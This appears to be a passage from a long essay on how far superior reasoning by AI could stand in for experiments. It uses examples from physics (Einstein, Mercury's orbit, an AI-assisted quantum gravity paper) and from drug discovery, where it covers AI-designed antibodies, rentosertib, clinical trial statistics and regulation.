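An early attempt to automate this kind of discovery shows how much work goes into making the list. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University described a program that found laws of motion in measurements of swinging pendulums. The researchers chose heavy pendulums that air resistance hardly affects, gave the program positions and velocities instead of raw video, and told it to look for quantities that stay constant. One critic compared this to supplying 89 of the 90 bits of the answer. Some of Yudkowsky's readers saw the program as a small step towards the superintelligence with the webcam, but Yudkowsky agreed that the result did not support his claim.

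Thinking of a hypothesis is not enough to justify believing it. A doctor who lists the right disease among 500 possibilities has not yet made a diagnosis. For an apple near the ground, the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory differ by about one part in a billion, too little for video frames of its fall to be evidence for one over the other. The choice between them therefore depends on how probable each theory was before the frames were seen.

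The best reply in the comments was about those odds. The commenter argued that Newton's theory seems like the natural default only because people learn it first and find its mathematics easier. General relativity might be about as simple, he said, to a mind that knew curved geometry as well as people know flat geometry. titotal answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write and fewer lines of code to simulate. The commenter replied that a theory can be slow to simulate and still have simple laws, and that Solomonoff induction penalises only length. titotal then conceded that general relativity could count as the simplest theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about light and electricity, but pointed out that a reasoner with three frames would know none of it. The commenter did not defend the claim about three frames.

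Another reply is that the apple itself is evidence. Apples, and people who build cameras, can exist only under laws that allow stable matter and chemistry, which Newton's mechanics alone probably doesn't. This supports quantum theory much more than general relativity, since chemists can explain apples without curved space. titotal had also deliberately used computer graphics for the post's pictures of an apple and some grass, and the software that made them contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. A commenter answered that somebody in a real world must have made the graphics. That is true, but the reasoner then has to infer the world from an artist's idea of an apple.

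Yudkowsky's claim is therefore plausible if it is only about listing theories, at least for a mind far beyond any that exists. But titotal's rebuttal seems right if the claim is about which theory to believe. As titotal acknowledges, any real AI would be better informed than the one with the webcam. Astronomers work out what distant stars are made of from a little light, but only because earlier laboratory experiments showed which elements produce which colours. An AI that has read the scientific literature has those results too, so it can learn far more from a few new bits than a mind starting from nothing could.

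### What Einstein had to go on

In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as a real example of how far someone can get with little data. By 1915 he knew that Newton's law of gravity worked very well for ordinary, weak gravity. Experiments had shown that different materials fall at the same rate to better than one part in ten million. His special theory of relativity, which grew out of the study of light and electricity, implied that no signal can travel faster than light. This conflicted with Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly.

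He also knew about a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun slowly moves around the Sun. Seen from Earth, it moves by about 5,600 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The slow turning of the Earth's own axis accounts for about 5,025 of these and the pull of the other planets for about 532, which leaves 43. titotal gives 38, which was the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859. General relativity adds a shift on every orbit of

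6πGM / [c<sup>2</sup>a(1 − e<sup>2</sup>)]

where M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 orbits a century make 43. Astronomers had already measured every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

This match provided surprisingly few bits of evidence. Suppose a wrong theory was equally likely to predict any value from −100 to +100 arcseconds, and that anything within one arcsecond of 43 counts as a match. A wrong theory would then match 1% of the time, so the match multiplies the odds in favour of general relativity by 100, or about 6.6 bits. That is enough to choose among a few dozen theories but not among a trillion. It was enough for Einstein because his other requirements had already eliminated nearly every alternative. But astronomers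 needed more than a century of careful observation to obtain those few bits, and a video of an apple does not contain them.

Mercury's orbit alone did not single out general relativity either. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall had proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, a number he chose to fit Mercury's orbit. His law accounts for Mercury's 43 arcseconds as well as general relativity does. But by 1903, Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's orbit had shown that Hall's law predicted too much motion for the Moon. Existing observations of a different kind could therefore decide between the two theories. Cases like this best support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that thinking harder can sometimes replace an experiment because earlier data already contain the answer.

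They even say that general relativity was clearly correct before anyone tested it on new data. In their view, scientists insist on new observations only because they are prone to hindsight and fooling themselves. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) takes the more traditional view that explaining a known result and predicting an unknown one carry different weight.

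Under the updating rule, it doesn't matter when somebody made an observation, but it does matter how many theories they tried. If a theorist works through 100 wrong drafts, each with a 1% chance of matching Mercury's orbit by luck, there is a 63% chance that at least one will match. Einstein had tried only a few, and he had known since 1913 that an earlier version gave about 18 arcseconds, so his match in 1915 was still strong evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore seem right that an honest reasoner could have been fairly confident in 1915. An AI that can produce thousands of theories in a day would have to discount its matches much more heavily than Einstein did.

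The new test came during the solar eclipse of May 1919, when Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues measured how far the Sun bends passing starlight. General relativity predicts 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, twice the Newtonian estimate. Eddington considered three possible results: no bending, the Newtonian amount and Einstein's amount. If all three had been equally likely, the result would have provided only 1.6 bits of information, but no earlier observation had provided that information.

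The eclipse test came about three and a half years after Einstein finished the theory, not eight years as Yudkowsky and Soares say. Eight years would fit his first prediction, in 1911, which was only half the right amount. A German expedition set out to test that prediction in 1914, but the outbreak of war prevented the measurement. A successful measurement would have contradicted him. Even with good principles and years of thought, Einstein was wrong by a factor of two until he found the rest of the theory. Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 could do better.

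### A quantum theory of gravity in 400 million tokens

Physicists today have far more data than Einstein had, but almost none of it helps them combine general relativity with quantum theory. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, and quantum theory describes matter on the smallest scales. When physicists apply the standard methods of quantum theory to gravity, they get infinite answers that they cannot remove in the usual way.

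In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who is affiliated with Stanford University and also works at OpenAI, published *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran 2026), which proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. He thanks OpenAI for the computing power and says he developed several of the calculations and proofs over many months in detailed collaboration with its model GPT-6 Astra. The website Defector gave a different account, reporting that he had used 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that an AI model reads and writes) and had failed to produce a realistic theory.

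In the paper, Chandrasekaran considers a region of space and time whose boundary consists of the paths of light rays. He first solves some of Einstein's equations on this boundary, which leaves fewer quantities that can vary freely, and then applies the rules of quantum theory to those. As a check, he calculates how a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, appears and disappears. His method gives a finite answer where the standard approximation gives an infinite one. He also derives a known formula for the entropy of black holes and recovers Einstein's equations as an approximation.

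Jonathan Oppenheim (2026), a physicist who works on a rival approach, thinks the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* argues that there are many ways to solve the equations before applying quantum theory, and that they will almost certainly lead to different theories. Oppenheim adds that Chandrasekaran assumes the new theory has the central symmetry of general relativity instead of proving it, and recovers Einstein's equations using a mathematical object that the paper never constructs. Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this kind of theory. They found 21, and judged that the paper solved one minor obstacle, sidestepped seven, dealt with six by assumption and did not mention the other seven. He did not check every detail of their work, but he knows the field well enough to be confident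 in their overall verdict.

Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* quotes harsher critics. The mathematician Peter Woit called the paper worthless nonsense and a publicity stunt, and the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer said it contains no testable hypotheses. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri noted, however, that before AI the amount of work in it would have taken years.

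The model's ability to calculate was probably not the main difficulty. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test for which the physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems that each take a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with one prompt per problem, at an average cost of less than three dollars each. Its score seemed to be just under 90% until it pointed out errors in the human solutions. But each problem came with its assumptions and a definite question, whereas a quantum theory of gravity requires someone to decide what to assume. In an October talk about another project, Chandrasekaran said that his part of the work was choosing the question and the physical assumptions, and that human judgement is needed to tell whether a result is legitimate where no formal check exists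 (Exame, *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica*, 2026).

Most of Oppenheim's objections are about whether the theory is complete and consistent, which someone could in principle settle by thought alone. A better mind might resolve all of these without a new experiment, so the attempt is better evidence of what one physicist and one model managed in 2026 than of a permanent limit.

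It could then run into the same problem as the reasoner with the webcam. String theory and loop quantum gravity are already detailed candidates, and no experiment has distinguished between them. At the surface of the Sun, quantum effects should change the pull of gravity by only about one part in 10<sup>87</sup>, so centuries of astronomical records would look the same under any theory that agrees with general relativity on large scales. Thought alone could still be enough if only one consistent theory agrees with everything physicists have already measured, but nobody knows whether that is the case.

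## Designing a drug that works without trials

An AI can't identify a working drug through consistency alone, though it might be able to identify a theory of gravity that way. Countless molecules are chemically possible, and nearly all are useless as medicines. Whether a molecule helps patients depends on how human bodies happen to work, which people have only partly recorded.

To design a drug that works the first time, a system would have to predict four things correctly: what in the body drives the disease (the target, usually a protein), which molecule will attach to that target and change what it does, what else the molecule will do in the body, and whether patients will get better. If each prediction independently had an 80% chance of being right, all four would be right only 41% of the time.

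### Molecules that bind

AI has improved most at designing molecules that attach to a given target, especially antibodies. Antibodies are proteins that each attach to one particular molecule, which makes them useful as medicines. Companies usually find them by immunising animals or by screening up to billions of variants in the laboratory. Before 2025, fewer than one in a thousand computer-designed antibodies typically attached to their target.

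Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) describes Chai-2, an AI model for zero-shot design, which means producing a working molecule without rounds of laboratory correction. A user gives the model the structure of a target and marks up to four points where the antibody should attach. The model then generates the antibody loops that contact the target. The company chose 52 proteins for which the public database of protein structures contained no antibody, and tested up to 20 designs of each type per target. Of 701 designs, 109 (15.5%) bound to their target, and 26 of the 52 targets had at least one design that bound.

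If every design had the average 15.5% chance of binding, testing 13 or 14 designs per target should have found a binder for about 90% of the targets. It found one for only half, so Chai-2 must work well on some targets and poorly or not at all on others.

Later that year, Nabla Bio's *JAM-2* (2025) reported results for 16 of the same targets. Nabla tested 45 designs per target in each of two formats. On average, 39% of the smaller antibodies and 18% of the full-length ones bound, and every target had at least one binder. Nabla made several times as many attempts per target as Chai, which accounts for part of the difference. In the smaller format, JAM-2 succeeded on four targets where Chai-2 had failed, but failed on one where every Chai-2 design had bound. Nabla suspects that Chai's version of that target made weak binding look stronger. *Agent-guided de novo design of nanobody binders against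 a novel cancer target* warns that published hit rates, which range from 0.1% to 39%, are hard to compare because laboratories define hits differently and choose targets of different difficulty.

A hit also needs more work before it can become a medicine. Chai had not yet confirmed that its antibodies attach at the intended place, and had tested only antibody fragments. Nabla went further and checked hundreds of designs for problems such as clumping and sticking to the wrong things. More than half met the industry's basic criteria. NanoImaging Services' *Cryo-EM Validates an AI-Designed Antibody* describes how a partner laboratory used an electron microscope to determine the structure of a later JAM-2 design, which attaches to a fragment of a mutated cancer protein.

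Most pills contain molecules much smaller than antibodies. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, has a system called IsoDDE for designing these smaller molecules. Dubach (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* that IsoDDE doubled the performance of AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's model for predicting molecular structures, on hard test cases and outperformed the standard physics-based methods. Those tests measured predictions, so they don't give a hit rate like the ones for antibodies.

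It is unclear how much of this is insight. In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan, who works for the cancer-drug company Noetik, describes how researchers worked before BindCraft, another popular design program. They generated hundreds of thousands of random protein fragments, had AlphaFold predict how each would fit the target, and kept the best-scoring ones. He says BindCraft only compresses that work, though he considers compression on such a scale transformative. As in the earlier search example, the programs have learned which options to skip. Since laboratory screening can often find binders for the same targets, most of these results fit the first reading, in which AI reaches the same answers sooner. Nabla's best candidates for an exception are antibodies against two receptors embedded in the cell membrane, a class of target on which screening often fails. 86 of 736 designs bound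 to one receptor and 28 of 728 bound to the other, but people had already found antibodies against both.

The practical gain from AI is faster drug design. In Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a Reuters story, the drug company Novo Nordisk says AI has cut the rounds of designing, making and testing new molecules from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four. That shortens this stage from about 64 weeks to 12, out of the 10 to 15 years it takes to bring a drug to market.

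### The right target

Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* reports that most drugs that fail in trials bind their targets well, but the targets are the wrong ones. Daphne Koller, who founded the drug developer Insitro, compares drugs to keys and targets to locks. AI is getting better at making keys, but for many diseases nobody knows which lock to open.

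One reason is that tissue samples show what occurs together but not what causes what. A protein may be unusually active in diseased tissue because it drives the disease, because the disease switches it on, or because the body makes it as a defence. Blocking it would help in the first case, do nothing in the second and do harm in the third. Like the video of the apple, one sample does not identify the cause, because it can look the same in all three cases.

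Records of people's genes and health can sometimes identify a good drug target without a trial, but they can be a poor guide to how much patients will benefit. Some people are born with a broken copy of the gene for PCSK9, a protein that affects cholesterol. In 2006 researchers reported that Black Americans with such a copy had 28% less LDL cholesterol than others and 88% less coronary heart disease. Heart disease can't change the genes someone was born with, so this was strong evidence that blocking PCSK9 would help, and drugs that do so reached the market in 2015. But in a later trial with 27,564 patients, one of these drugs reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by only 15% over about two years. People with the broken gene had had low cholesterol all their lives, which probably explains much of the difference.

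AI has also proposed targets of its own. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how the company Insilico Medicine used AI to look for a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. The system picked out a protein called TNIK. According to Zuojun Xu, the physician who leads the current trial, nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before (quoted in a company announcement, Insilico Medicine 2026). This is the best candidate in medicine for AI coming up with an idea that no person had had. But the system found TNIK by analysing which genes are active in cells, and people could have analysed such data too, so the case does not show that they would never have had the idea.

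A new target is also riskier. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but it failed in an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Many companies prefer familiar targets. Bruce Booth, an investor quoted by Hindustan Times, counts more than 100 drug programmes for each of the eight most popular targets and expects AI to make the crowding worse.

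### Virtual cells and side effects

A drug can have the right target and still fail. It may also bind other proteins, or the cell may respond by switching on a second pathway that does the same job as the blocked one. Researchers hope to predict such effects with "virtual cells", which are models trained on data from cells with an altered gene or an added drug. The models predict how gene activity will change after an alteration that wasn't in that data.

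In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. One task used an experiment in which researchers had boosted 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models had to predict the effects of pairs they had not seen. None of them did better than a method that added the effects of boosting each gene alone. If boosting gene A raises the activity of some other gene by three units and boosting gene B lowers it by one, this method predicts that boosting both will raise it by two.

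The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported the same year that its model State did beat simple methods, after training on many more altered cells. The result on pairs of genes therefore seems partly due to too little data, but the weakness remains. *AI In Life Sciences* (2026), an A&O Shearman report that draws on a panel discussion with investors and company scientists, notes that biological models still struggle with problems unlike their training data. A drug with a new target usually poses such a problem. A patient is also much more complex than a cell, and Mahajan thinks there is currently no way to simulate a human on a computer.

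### Rentosertib's first test in patients

Drugs normally go through three phases of clinical trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a few people, Phase 2 tests for an effect, and Phase 3 confirms it in many patients. Insilico used AI to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks TNIK, and had a candidate about 18 months after it started looking for a target. The drug then passed a Phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers.

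AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes the next step, a trial whose results Insilico and its partners published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to receive a placebo (17 patients) or one of three dosing schedules (18 each), and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The trial lasted 12 weeks and mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath.

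This capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group that took 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 in the placebo group. Both averages are uncertain because there were so few patients. The 95% confidence intervals run from 10.9 to 185.9 for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. A rough calculation from these figures gives a difference between the groups of about 119 millilitres, with an interval from slightly below zero to nearly 250, so rentosertib may work very well or hardly at all.

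Serious adverse events affected three of the 17 patients on placebo and seven of the 18 who took 60 mg once a day. The numbers in the other two groups were two and four. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. These numbers are also too small to support firm conclusions, but a designer working only on a computer would have had to foresee harms like these.

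### The most advanced candidates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet approved a drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Three candidates are close to approval.

| Drug | Disease | Target known before? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Yes | FDA decision due in the first quarter of 2027 |
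| Rentosertib | Pulmonary fibrosis | Not for this disease | In Phase 3 since September 2026 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Yes | In two Phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people |

Zasocitinib has by far the best evidence. In its two main trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. But it is doubtful whether it counts as an AI drug. The company Nimbus found it by using physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and Nimbus's head of research has rejected the label "first AI-approved drug". Fierce Biotech's *Takeda's zasocitinib proves 'top-notch' for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* notes that an older drug already acts on the same protein. Zasocitinib's success is therefore good evidence that computers can help make a better molecule for a known target, but it tells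 us little about whether they can find the target.

Rentosertib is a better test of that. Its Phase 3 trial should include about 320 patients in China, who will take the drug or a placebo for a year. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, and Xu thinks approval will take three to four years from the start of the trial if all goes well.

In March 2026, researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in clinical trials, up from about 117 eight months earlier. None comes from Isomorphic, although it raised $5 billion in November. Its head, Demis Hassabis, said in January that he expected the first human trials to begin by the end of 2026, but in November the company was still preparing for them.

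### How often drugs fail

Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives success rates for the whole industry from 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | Share that pass | Share of all drugs entering Phase 1 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 28% | 13% |
| Phase 3 | 55% | 7.2% |
| Approval | 92% | 6.7% |

The overall rate had been 10.4% in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. Norstella attributes the decline partly to harder diseases and partly to competition, since companies often drop a drug when a rival's looks better. So some drugs counted as failures could have helped patients. Still, Phase 2 eliminates the largest share of drugs, and it is the first phase that properly tests whether acting on the target helps.

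AI seems to have helped with the molecule more than with the target. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* cites an analysis in which drugs from AI companies passed Phase 1 about 80 to 90% of the time but Phase 2 only about 40%, roughly the historical rate. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a similar pattern at small companies, where 75% of AI-enabled programmes passed Phase 1 but they did no better than others in Phase 2. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* dispute even the Phase 1 advantage, pointing out that most AI programmes work on established biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

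PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a more favourable Phase 2 success rate, 45% against 29% for the industry. But the samples are very small. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a Phase 2 rate of 40% and only ten completed trials by AI-focused companies. If the 40% means four successes in ten, the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%.

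Better molecules alone wouldn't get most drugs to market. If AI raised the pass rate in Phase 1 from 47% to 85% and changed nothing else, 12% of drugs would reach the market instead of 6.7%. Even if no drug failed in Phase 1 or at approval, only 15% would reach the market. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, hopes for a similar success rate, with AI raising the share of drugs that succeed from 8% to 12% within a decade. He thinks AI could also cut average development time from 12 years to about eight.

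### How accurate a predictor would have to be

Suppose a system predicts whether a drug will succeed before anyone has taken it. It correctly classifies 90% of the drugs that would succeed and 90% of those that would fail. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are good, it selects 90 of them, but also 90 of the 900 bad ones. A drug it selects therefore has only a 50% chance of working. At 99% accuracy, it selects 99 good drugs and nine bad ones, so the chance rises to about 92%.

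| Accuracy on both successes and failures | Chance that a selected drug works, if 10% of candidates do | The same, if 6.7% do |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 39% |
| 99% | 92% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Under the updating rule, a candidate starts at odds of 1 to 9. To reach 99% certainty, evidence must multiply those odds by 891, which takes about 9.8 bits. That is a small amount of information, slightly less than the 10 bits needed to pick one compound out of 1,024. But it has to be about what this molecule does in people, and perhaps nobody has recorded it before the first trial.

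A predictor that was right 90% of the time would still transform the industry, because companies would need to put only about two drugs through trials for each success, instead of ten. But about half the drugs selected this way would be useless or harmful, so a doctor could hardly prescribe one based on the prediction alone.

Rare harms are harder still. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among n patients is

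1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>n</sup>

which reaches 95% at about 30,000 patients. With 3,000 patients, a large number for a Phase 3 trial, it is only 26%. Even one case may prove nothing if untreated people sometimes have the same problem. This also weakens the argument for trials, because they miss most rare harms too, and regulators rely on monitoring after approval to find them. A simulation that could predict such harms from a drug's chemistry would offer something that no ordinary trial does.

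### The case for smaller trials, or none

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He expected clinical trials to slow this down less than people assume. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting their benefit takes a huge study. When something works very well, as the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 did, approval can take months.

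The statistics support him on this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two recovery rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> at the usual standard of significance, a trial needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

patients in each group. If half of untreated patients recover and a drug raises that to 55%, the trial needs about 1,560 patients per group. If the drug raises it to 90%, the trial needs 17.

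The success rates for zasocitinib's trials were about 70% with the drug and 12% with a placebo. With rates that far apart, about eight patients per group would have been enough to show that the drug beats a placebo (the formula is rough for such small groups). Takeda, which bought the drug from Nimbus, tested it in nearly 3,000 people. The trials also compared it with an existing drug, followed patients for up to a year and looked for side effects. A drug's effectiveness doesn't reduce the number of people needed for those purposes.

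Amodei has since suggested in an interview that trials might take one year, but he does not expect them to disappear. On the day Anthropic went public in November 2026, he said that trials and experiments would still take time.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil goes further in a 2024 article in *The Economist*, quoted by Econlib. He expects AI to simulate groups of proteins, then cells, tissues and organs, and finally the whole body, so that digital trials would replace human ones. He argues that even a Phase 3 trial probably doesn't include one person who matches a given patient in genes, habits, other illnesses and other medicines. That is a real weakness of trials, which mostly measure averages. But simulating one patient requires information about how patients differ, and Kurzweil himself says that this will take much more laboratory research.

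His idea has a precedent. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of automatic insulin systems. Researchers had decades of measurements of how insulin and blood sugar affect each other, and could describe the process with a fairly small set of equations. For most diseases they have neither the measurements nor the equations. The simulation also replaced only the animal tests, and the devices still went through human trials.

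Yudkowsky and Soares describe a way to skip tests by building for the ten best guesses at once, which suits machines better than medicines. For a disease with ten possible targets, it could mean a treatment that acts on all ten, and the patient would risk side effects from each action. The method could be more useful for choices with few drawbacks, such as a dose that would be safe at any plausible rate at which the liver removes the drug.

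Some ways of shrinking trials already exist. Sanofi used AI to combine early biological data on an asthma drug and skipped a study comparing doses, which it says saved at least a year. Other companies use AI to choose patients. After a cancer drug fails, doctors often find that a small fraction of patients responded to it. If only one patient in five responds, the average benefit is a fifth as large, and a trial needs about 25 times as many people to detect it than if everyone responded. A model that could pick out the responders in advance would make most of those extra patients unnecessary. Mahajan cites a test by the company Artera AI that predicts which men with prostate cancer will benefit from a hormone treatment. The FDA has accepted the test, although nobody can say exactly which features the model uses. Artera trained it entirely on samples from old Phase 3 trials, which evidently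 contained useful information that nobody had extracted.

### Measurements that nobody has made

The publication Transformer argues the opposite, that a model cannot learn from measurements nobody has made. AlphaFold worked because biologists had spent 50 years determining protein structures and storing them in a standard format. Nobody has a comparable record of how a cancer develops inside a living person. Measuring what is in a cell usually kills it, so a tissue sample shows each cell at only a single moment. Records of past trials are also incomplete. Mahajan says researchers often measured only one or two substances in a sample and may then have thrown it away.

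A much better mind could extract more from these records than people have, as Artera's test suggests, but it couldn't recover what the discarded samples contained. It would need new measurements, and some of them are slow. For example, testing whether a drug extends the lives of monkeys requires following them until they die.

Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* uses osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, to show that good predictions don't necessarily lead to quick trials. Tests on rats predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work, and 83.7% of these drugs pass Phase 3, compared with 57.8% of drugs in general. Yet the trials typically involve 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two candidates are now in late-stage trials. The trials are so large because fractures are rare. If 3% of untreated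 patients and 2% of treated ones break a particular bone during the study, the formula above gives about 3,800 patients per group. Researchers have to wait for these fractures to happen, however well they can predict the drug's effect.

Regulators could instead accept a measurement that changes earlier, such as bone density. Teslo describes how researchers took 12 years to get bone density qualified for this purpose, and blames scattered data, weak incentives and a slow approval process more than scientific difficulty. So institutions cause part of the delay that people attribute to biology. AI could help find such measurements, but the models would need data from long trials to identify the reliable ones.

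Recruiting patients takes time as well. Roland reports that trials took longer in 2025, partly because of enrolment, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) adds that the gaps between trials grew by three months. Teslo treats the speed of trials as largely separate from how good the drugs are. That seems right for the trials themselves but less so for the gaps. A company that gives a drug a 10% chance of success has good reason to wait for one trial's results before paying for the next, but if it could rightly give the drug a 90% chance, it could start preparing both at once.

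Teslo also distinguishes trials that confirm what a drug does from trials in which researchers learn about the disease. Early trials in a few patients are mostly the second kind, and a better model would need more of them. In Australia, researchers can start most such trials once an ethics committee agrees and they have notified the regulator. By informal estimates, this is about twice as fast as in the United States. Teslo would like the FDA to adopt a similar system for most early trials.

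### What a system could know and what others could trust

Even if a future system could predict trial results with 99% accuracy, patients and regulators would need some reason to believe it, particularly when the company that owns the system also profits from the drug. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, the system would have to make about 300 predictions in a row without a mistake, each checked against a real trial. It would have to do this separately for drugs that succeed, because a system that always predicted failure would be right about nine times out of ten. About 79 new drugs reached patients worldwide in 2025, so 300 successes amount to nearly four years of the world's new drugs.

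The system could therefore be reliable years before anyone was justified in relying on it. During those years, people would still learn a great deal from a trial of a drug that was going to work, even though the result would add almost nothing to what the system already knew. Explanations could shorten the wait if they cited existing measurements that people could check for themselves. This depends on whether people can follow the system's reasoning, so the difference between the third and fourth readings would matter to patients.

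Regulators accept simulated evidence for some questions and not for others. The FDA has published draft guidance on how companies may use AI in applications, and reports more than 1,500 submissions that involve AI. It has issued ten guiding principles with the European Medicines Agency. In *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, published by the Petrie-Flom Center, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi summarise the FDA's approach as testing whether a model is credible for the specific decision it supports.

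Epstein and Niazi compare a biosimilar, which is a near copy of a complex medicine that doctors already use, with an Alzheimer's drug whose target nobody has tested in people. If laboratory analysis shows that the biosimilar matches the original closely enough, a new trial of whether it works adds little, and the FDA increasingly agrees that companies can leave it out. Epstein and Niazi think that no algorithm's confidence can replace a trial of the Alzheimer's drug. They are right about any algorithm without a long record of correct predictions about such drugs, and no current algorithm has one.

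Between these cases, regulators accept models that make a trial smaller without replacing it. The company Unlearn.AI uses data from past trials to predict how each patient would have fared without treatment. One use of such predictions is to replace the placebo group, but then any error in the model looks like an effect of the drug. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency accepted a more cautious method from the same company. It keeps a real placebo group and uses the predictions only to remove some of the variation between patients. If the predictions have a correlation of r with what happens, the trial needs fewer patients by a factor of

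1 − r<sup>2</sup>

so a correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of them and a correlation of 0.9 saves 81%. Since chance still decides who gets the drug, a bad model makes the trial less efficient but doesn't make a useless drug look effective. Regulators can therefore accept the method without having to trust the model.

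## Building new technologies without trial and error

Engineers have an advantage over drug developers because they can choose the parts of what they build. A bridge designer can order beams of a known strength, but a drug developer has to work with patients' livers as they are. A new machine should therefore often be easier to get right the first time than a new medicine.

To build a new device without trial and error, a designer must know the laws that govern it, be able to calculate what follows from them as accurately as the device requires, and have parts that behave as specified. An ordinary road bridge meets all three conditions. A telescope may fall short on the third because of a loose bolt. With a new alloy, the problem is usually the calculation, which is where better thinking helps most.

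### Six substitutes for experiments

In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways thinking can replace experiments or speed them up. Engineers already use all six, and each has a drawback.

Old data sometimes contain discoveries that people have missed. *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (Zhao, 2026) describes ElementsClaw, a Chinese AI system that looks for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. It found one in an existing database, where researchers had overlooked it. It found another only after correcting a wrong crystal structure in the records, so anyone who relies on old data also relies on its mistakes. Researchers still had to make both materials to confirm the predictions.

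A quick test can replace a slow one. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes how researchers predicted the lifetime of batteries from their first charging cycles, which let them compare 224 fast-charging methods in 16 days. Running every battery until it wore out would have taken more than 500 days. But the quick test may measure the wrong thing. A robot in another project searched for liquids that conduct well, but the researchers then had to test them in real batteries, because good conductivity does not guarantee a good battery.

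Many cheap, imprecise tests can replace one precise test. If each measurement is typically off by 10% and the errors are independent, the average of 100 measurements is typically off by only 1%. A robotic laboratory called Rainbow took a similar approach, making 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals. But, as with the videos of the apple, errors that all the tests share do not average out. If every small batch cools faster than a large one would, thousands of small batches won't show how a large one will turn out. So Rainbow's developers also had to scale up production, which they did 30-fold.

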